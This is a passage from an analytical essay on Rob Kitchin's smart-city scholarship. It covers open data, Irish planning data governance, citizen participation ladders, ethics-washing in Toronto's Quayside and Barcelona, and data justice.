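The demands for proof of need, an end date and a way to challenge misuse fill gaps in the 2016 assessment. In Israel, for example, the authorities isolated people on the basis of phone tracking, without a test, and those people found it difficult to get mistakes corrected. An end date guards against what Kitchin calls control creep, when a system built for one purpose is later used for policing or surveillance.

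Consent comes up here too, which is reasonable because people can decline an app more easily than a street camera. But employers or governments can take that choice away. India made its app compulsory for all employees, with fines or prison for people who refused. Elsewhere, public pressure helped lead several countries to change their apps to keep most data on people's phones instead of a central server.

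### Open data

Governments can also publish their data so that outsiders can check what they do. Kitchin has long supported this, and since 2006 has led an observatory that publishes Irish government datasets and maps. But in *Four critiques of open data initiatives* (Kitchin, 2013), an extract adapted from *The Data Revolution*, he warned that publishing data doesn't automatically give citizens more power.

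One problem is funding, because the data are free to users but somebody has to pay to maintain them. Another is quality, because many sites were little more than collections of files, and agencies tended to release what was easy and harmless rather than what was useful. In Britain, journalists took a brief interest in a large release of government spending data in 2010 and then mostly stopped using them.

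Open data can also help people who already have power. Kitchin gives the example of a project to digitise land records in the Indian state of Karnataka. It was meant to help the poor, but people with money and skills used the records to take land from them. The harm came from unequal resources as well as from publication, so keeping the records closed wouldn't necessarily have protected poor landholders from officials who already had access.

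His last criticism, which draws on the researcher Jo Bates, is that businesses get expensive public data for free, while the agency that produced the data loses income and may later buy services based on them. Steven Adler of IBM replied under the post that taxpayers had already paid for the data, so withholding them was a disservice to the public. He also expected working business models to develop over time. eaves.ca's *The Importance of Open Data Critiques* (2013) urged other advocates to read the criticisms, but noted that this didn't mean agreeing with them.

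Adler makes a good case for publishing the data, but publishing it doesn't settle who will be able to use it. For example, Davret, Kayanan and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and development of a planning data ecosystem*, report that two private companies in Ireland copy public planning and building records daily or weekly, clean them and link them to other data. The companies then sell tools for following a development from permission to completion, which the state finds hard to do with its own records.

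### Data governance in Irish planning

A team including Davret, Kayanan and Kitchin studied this system in 2023. They interviewed 29 officials in 13 organisations and examined the software that councils use to process planning applications. The agency that commissioned the work also makes some of that software, and it preferred that the researchers not record the interviews. The findings are nonetheless unflattering, and many come from examining the systems themselves.

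Nobody is in charge of Ireland's planning data system as a whole. The country's 31 local authorities used three main programs, and five councils had each set up the same program differently. One program required planners to fill in 65 fields, another 40 and another 21. A housing scheme gets one reference number when the developer applies, another if there is an appeal and another when building starts, and the systems don't necessarily share them. Most of the officials knew little about the system beyond the parts they used.

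The effects are clearest in the national statistics. Every month the statistics office asks each council for 14 pieces of information about planning applications. Some councils ignore its template, and some send screenshots or printed tables. Cleaning up the responses can take a month, though the team's accounts differ on whether this needs one person or six.

In *The digital turn in planning and the production of 'good enough' planning systems*, Kayanan, Mutter and colleagues (2025) nonetheless conclude that the system is "good enough" for its original job. Councils decide applications, and a national body hears appeals. A homeowner who is refused an extension therefore knows who made the decision and who can overturn it. The driver with the mistaken fine would know less under the 2016 design. It is much harder to hold anyone accountable for answering a national question, such as how many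 permitted homes builders have finished.

Kitchin's nine questions would be difficult to answer here, because an assessor would first have to find out which systems exist and where the data go. The answers would also go out of date quickly. The team's work on data sharing, summarised in Data Stories' *New paper* (2025), found that data don't really flow, because the sender keeps the original and the recipient gets a copy. Both may then change or combine what they hold. A council that approves one transfer can still lose control of later copies.

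Better rules wouldn't fix all of this, because councils also lack staff. Local authority employment fell by 24% between 2008 and 2015, and in 2022 officials estimated that planning departments needed 541 new posts. Some planners enter only the required fields, and many departments lack the time or expertise to repair a broken data link. Kitchin described his 2016 proposals as relatively inexpensive because they mostly redeployed existing staff, but that looks optimistic for departments this short of people.

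The government has been planning to add several hundred planners and to introduce a shared reference number and one national system that councils could not alter. A single system would make records comparable, but some councils want to keep choosing their own software and may resist it. Kayanan and colleagues are also wary of using AI to solve these problems, warning that a tool that produces false information or whose reasoning can't be seen could make a "good enough" system unacceptable.

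## Citizens' power and the limits of procedural ethics

In Ireland, anyone can object to a planning application before the council decides on it, but residents seldom get a similar say before a council installs sensors. Kitchin observes that officials often introduce such systems without involving elected politicians either. He and the sociologist Paolo Cardullo studied how much power residents have over a smart city's technology.

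### The scaffold of participation

Cardullo and Kitchin (2018), in *Being a 'citizen' in the smart city*, start from a 1969 paper by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning. Her eight-rung ladder ranks forms of participation by how much say citizens have in the result. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials steer or educate people without listening to them. Informing, consultation and placation give people information or a voice, but officials still decide, so Arnstein called this tokenism. Only the top three rungs let citizens share in decisions or make them.

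Cardullo and Kitchin added a ninth rung, choice, for the customer who can pick a provider but can't change the service. They also added columns for people's roles and actions, the political ideas behind a scheme, and whether it comes from above or from residents. Because some entries span several rungs, Cardullo and Kitchin call the result a scaffold. They count sixteen roles, although their table lists seventeen.

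| Level | Rungs, highest first | Roles | Dublin examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Leader, member, decision-maker, maker, co-creator | Code for Ireland, Tog, hackathons, Dublin Beta |
| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, information | Proposer, participant, tester, player, recipient | Fix-Your-Street, CIVIQ, Smart Stadium, Dublin Dashboard |
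| Consumerism | Choice | Resident, consumer | Smart meters, smart buildings, phone apps |
| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Patient, learner, user, product, data-point | Dublin Bikes, Smart Dublin, traffic control |

The examples come from fieldwork between 2014 and 2016. The research team interviewed about two hundred people involved in smart city projects, wrote several detailed case studies, and attended dozens of meetings. One of the two authors sat on the steering group of Smart Dublin, the joint smart city office of Dublin's four councils. The two authors tried to place Dublin's projects on the rungs of Arnstein's ladder, changed the ladder where it didn't work, and then used the new version to judge the same projects. This is a sensible way to build a classification, but it doesn't test whether other researchers or residents would place the projects on the same rungs.

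A Dublin driver is a data-point for the traffic control system. A household with a smart meter is a consumer, which can run the washing machine when electricity is cheap but has no say in how the company runs the grid. Fans at Croke Park, an 80,000-seat stadium, were testers for a system that monitored crowds, and gave their "feedback" by turning up, perhaps without knowing it. Kitchin's own Dublin Dashboard reaches only the information rung.

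The authors struggled to find any real partnership near the top. Companies such as IBM and Intel helped sponsor hackathons, where programmers build software over a few days, and the sponsors set the aims. Dublin Beta tried out street improvements such as pop-up parks, but it depended on one council employee and closed in early 2017. The few examples of citizen control included Code for Ireland, whose members build civic apps, and Tog, a community workshop.

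The scaffold measures how much control people have, but not how much is at stake. Tog's members run their own workshop, which matters little to anyone else. Users of CIVIQ, an online consultation tool, can only comment, but the county development plans they comment on affect everyone. Full citizen control isn't always the best way to make a decision, either. Few bus passengers want to set signal timings, though many might like a vote on whether a full bus should get priority over a car. Cardullo and Kitchin acknowledge earlier critics who defended expert knowledge and doubted that citizen control makes a service more inclusive, but still advise cities to move as many projects as possible up the scaffold.

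### Citizens as customers

Companies and city governments responded to complaints about technocracy by calling their projects "citizen-focused". In *Smart urbanism and smart citizenship*, Cardullo and Kitchin (2019) examined what this label meant in the European Innovation Partnership for Smart Cities and Communities, a European Commission programme. They analysed the descriptions of 61 projects listed under "citizen focus" and interviewed a dozen people working on citizen engagement. They also held 20 short interviews with city officers and exhibitors at a 2017 trade fair in Barcelona.

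Most of the projects belonged on the lower rungs. Many offered people a free smart meter or encouraged them to save energy, and one planned an "empowering game" to change the habits of children aged 8 to 14 in social housing. At a public meeting in a British city, residents questioned one project's targets for electric cars and asked for fewer cars altogether, but the organisers had already committed to the targets.

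The best part of the paper explains why this keeps happening. A large grant application takes staff and money, so residents rarely lead one. In 2015, private individuals made up 2% of the programme's partners, compared with 26% for businesses and 36% for public authorities. Applicants also have to promise results before they receive the money to consult residents. One project leader wanted funders to stop setting goals in advance, but funders would then struggle to tell whether projects had spent the money well. A small first grant for consultation, with goals set afterwards, might satisfy both sides.

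The study covers what the projects promised, and the authors say they did not evaluate how well each one performed. The programme's website no longer has many of the original descriptions, which makes the classification harder to check.

Cardullo and Kitchin call the underlying idea neoliberal citizenship, in which consumer choice replaces rights that people once had as citizens. For instance, people can choose to live in a smart apartment in Dublin's redeveloped docklands only if they can afford it.

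In *Citizenship, Justice and the Right to the Smart City*, Kitchin, Cardullo and Di Feliciantonio (2018) propose a "right to the smart city" as an alternative. They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in the 1960s that residents should shape urban space as well as use it. Applied to technology, it means that all residents should share in the benefits and take a direct part in deciding what the technology is for. They should also be able to find out what data the city generates about them and challenge how it uses that data. The city would treat its data and infrastructure as common property and put rights and social justice ahead of the market.

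This is a moral and political claim that a resident could not take to court. It also leaves open how much would have to change. Some of the writers they rely on want cities that are no longer driven by capitalism, while many campaigners want fairer treatment within the present system. A council could start on fairer treatment next year, but it has little power to bring about the larger change.

### Procedural and normative ethics

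Kitchin makes a related distinction between procedural ethics, which concerns meeting rules on matters such as bias and transparency, and normative ethics, which asks what kind of society a system should serve. He draws it in slides for a March 2020 talk, *Ethics and Smart Cities*, adapting a table from *Data Feminism* by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. The procedural column includes fairness, accountability and transparency, and the opposite column includes equity, co-liberation and reflexivity.

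A council that uses cameras to charge drivers for entering the centre could apply both columns. Fairness would mean charging every driver by the same rule, while equity would mean asking whether a night cleaner with no bus home should pay as much as a banker who could take the train. Accountability would let a driver find out who issued a fine and get a mistake corrected. Co-liberation is the idea that unequal power harms everyone, so people should work together to undo it. Drivers and the residents who breathe their fumes might design the scheme together. Transparency would mean publishing the rules. Reflexivity would mean that officials ask how their own lives influenced those rules. If they all live outside the charging zone, for example, they might ask whether that affected where they drew it.

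In *The adoption gap*, a talk for the UN's telecommunications agency, Kitchin (2021) also contrasted technical standards with structural change. Standards may help cities avoid dependence on one supplier, but he worried that they could also entrench top-down management.

The table makes the division look cleaner than it is, especially for accountability. Under Bovens's definition, a parliament could demand to know why the charge exists, as well as whether staff followed the rules. Accountability is merely procedural if the forum's remit is narrow.

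### Two forms of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing usually refers to conduct such as a company setting up and publicising an ethics panel in the hope of avoiding legislation. In an essay for Maynooth University, written while the Quayside project in Toronto was still going ahead, Kitchin also applies the term to initiatives that avoid deeper questions of justice, whether intentionally or not. An example would be a council that corrects racial bias in its cameras but never asks whether it should be tracking people.

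The wider meaning captures a real danger, but "washing" implies deceit, and an engineer who honestly fixes a biased camera isn't deceiving anyone. The charge is also hard to refute, since almost every useful project leaves some large social question unaddressed. Kitchin warns against assuming that all ethics initiatives share the same faults, and compares two cities to show how much such initiatives vary.

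### Toronto

In October 2017, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs and the public agency Waterfront Toronto announced Quayside, a planned 12-acre neighbourhood full of sensors and networked services. Sidewalk Labs hoped to expand to another 800 acres, and proposed to run local services and levy taxes. Ann Cavoukian, a former information commissioner, resigned as a consultant because of privacy concerns, and residents formed a protest group called #BlockSidewalk.

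Kitchin lists the advisory groups, residents' panel and public forums that followed. He writes that they might do some good, but that they had "the appearance of ethics-washing exercises" designed to calm opponents of a huge property deal.

He had some grounds for suspicion, but he got one important detail wrong. He attributes the Digital Strategy Advisory Panel to Sidewalk Labs, but Waterfront Toronto set it up to advise the agency. In 2019 the panel published comments calling the company's plan "frustratingly abstract", which suggests it was not under the company's control. That October, the agency got the company to accept the original 12 acres and drop its proposal for a new body to govern data.

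Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Kitchin returned to the case in *Urban data power* (2022), which became a chapter of *Data Power in Action*. Some groups wanted changes and others wanted to end the project, so he rejects the David and Goliath account of a community defeating a corporation. Several people joined the company's initiatives to change it from inside, but later resigned. He thinks these struggles stalled the project and led the company to withdraw, but the pandemic makes it impossible to know whether they would have been enough on their own. If the company meant its panels to pacify the opposition, they failed. In 2022 Waterfront Toronto chose new developers, whose plan was mainly about housing and green space.

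### Barcelona

Barcelona's earlier smart city programme relied on partnerships with companies such as Cisco. After the housing activist Ada Colau became mayor in 2015, the city froze new smart city contracts and reviewed the existing ones. It then adopted technological sovereignty, the principle that city technology should serve residents and be under public control. In practice this meant open-source software, public control of data infrastructure, and Decidim, an online platform where residents debate and help write policies. The city held more than 700 public meetings alongside the online debate on its strategic plans.

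Kitchin concluded that Barcelona was practising "little, if any, ethics-washing", because it asked residents what values to pursue and even whether they wanted a smart city. His evidence was mostly the city's own aims and measures, and an interview with one of Decidim's main architects. The architect also said the council decides which topics to open for participation, so residents had less control than the language of sovereignty suggests.

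The record since then is mixed. The city launched its own electricity supplier in 2018. Colau's government also wanted to replace the city's largely private water company with a public one, but Spain's Supreme Court upheld the existing company in 2019. Colau lost office to the Socialist Jaume Collboni in 2023. Decidim has outlasted her government, and the EU used the software for its Conference on the Future of Europe. This record supports Kitchin's view that Barcelona did more than advertise its values, but it doesn't show that poorer residents gained power.

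He also judged the two cities by different standards, suspecting Toronto's motives and largely accepting Barcelona's. It would be fairer to compare what residents in each city could change or stop. By that measure, Toronto looks better than he suggested, though mainly because people fought the company and a public agency could refuse the company's terms.

### The 2016 advice reconsidered

The boards and assessments that Kitchin recommended to the Irish government in 2016 are mostly procedural and don't address whether a city should have a system at all. Smart Dublin has an advisory network of forty people that meets twice a year, which Cardullo and Kitchin classify as placation, a form of tokenism. The board Kitchin proposed would meet about as often and have more influence over strategy, but it would probably also count as placation or rank only slightly higher.

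The dates suggest that Kitchin did not change his mind. His paper attacking technocracy appeared in the same year as the government report. In 2018 he repeated the advice, recommending it as "not heavy handed", in the same chapter where he told cities to begin with normative questions.

He may instead have fitted his advice to the commission. The report was about data privacy and security, which would explain why he wrote so little in it about citizens' power. But the 2018 chapter had no government client, so the commission can't fully explain the mild tone.

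The evidence best supports a third reading, that these are two levels of one programme. In the March 2020 slides, Kitchin lists the 2016 measures as "practical tactics" and places them within a "holistic strategy" guided by ideas such as citizenship and social justice. Kitchin and colleagues had also written that people shouldn't stop tackling injustice in practical ways while they work out their principles.

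This makes his positions consistent, but a city can easily adopt the tactics and ignore the strategy, especially since the tactics cost less. Kitchin writes in his essay that well-meaning people can reinforce the conditions behind the problem they want to solve. His own oversight committee could do this by certifying a number-plate system as secure, which might make it harder for residents to argue that the city shouldn't have one. Still, drivers benefit when a city must delete old records, even if it never debates justice. The sensible fix is to keep the assessments and allow them to conclude that a system should be rejected.

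### Ethics and data justice

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use the language of ethics to fend off regulation. But she also warns against "ethics bashing", which reduces moral philosophy to things like ethics boards and then trivialises it. Kitchin mostly avoids this, since he wants cities to do more moral philosophy, but in his table he puts "ethics" opposite "justice", as if justice were not an ethical idea.

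The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, cautions that criticism of AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values it embodies. Kitchin's emphasis on structural power carries a similar risk. For example, a councillor could blame capitalism for a bad camera scheme to avoid explaining their own vote.

Kitchin gives data ethics more credit in *Urban data power*. He writes that campaigners helped bring about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights over their data and places duties on organisations that hold it. But he also reports the criticism that such rules curb particular practices while companies still profit from data and governments still use it to sort people.

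Data justice goes further by applying theories of social justice to the questions of who controls data, who benefits and who gets hurt. It includes data sovereignty, which is people's ability to control data about themselves. That idea began with the claims of Indigenous peoples. Activists pursue both through data activism. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles, for example, fights discriminatory police systems and also uses data in its own campaigns. Kitchin counts hackathons as activism too, although he and Cardullo had found that Dublin's served mainly to encourage new businesses.

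Participation also has drawbacks. Cardullo and Kitchin acknowledge that online consultation favours well-educated people who are comfortable with technology, and that organisers struggle to keep a crowd involved. Decidim's organisers combined the website with in-person meetings, which helps people who are not online but not those who work in the evenings. Proper engagement takes months, as one project worker told Cardullo and Kitchin, and Irish planning departments are already short of staff. Neither of the pair's papers on citizenship estimates the resources needed to move up the scaffold.

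Justice is also hard to turn into a test that an official can apply. Kitchin and colleagues concede that calling for a "just smart city" settles little, and set out seven theories of justice that would handle the same harm differently. Suppose an energy company uses personal data to charge some households more. A libertarian might call this a private matter between the company and its customers, an egalitarian would want the difference removed, and a utilitarian would weigh the total benefits against the harms. Kitchin and colleagues don't pick a theory, so the official has to choose. *Urban data power* is a little more practical, because it lists five forms of data justice, covering outcomes, processes, distribution, respect and voice. An official could work through these but would still have to decide how much inequality to accept.

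Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, propose benchmarks for judging whether a way of governing AI will redistribute power. The benchmarks cover public infrastructure and public goods, inclusiveness, contestability and accountability, and global responsibility. Here accountability is part of justice, whereas Kitchin's table treats it as a procedural concept opposed to justice.

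Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, welcomes the benchmarks as a vision but points to the powerful interests consolidating around AI. In their reply, *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*, Taylor and colleagues discuss whether the contest over AI has made data governance obsolete. The benchmarks could help a council compare two contracts, but would not give it more suppliers to choose from.

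*Data and Technological Spatial Politics*, a chapter by Baumann, Frenzel and ten others, including Kitchin, looks at AI as a local industry. It describes activists in Montreal who oppose the gentrification and displacement driven by a growing cluster of AI businesses. Community groups there make their own maps to help residents resist. An audit could find nothing wrong with the companies' algorithms and still miss the gentrification and displacement these residents object to.
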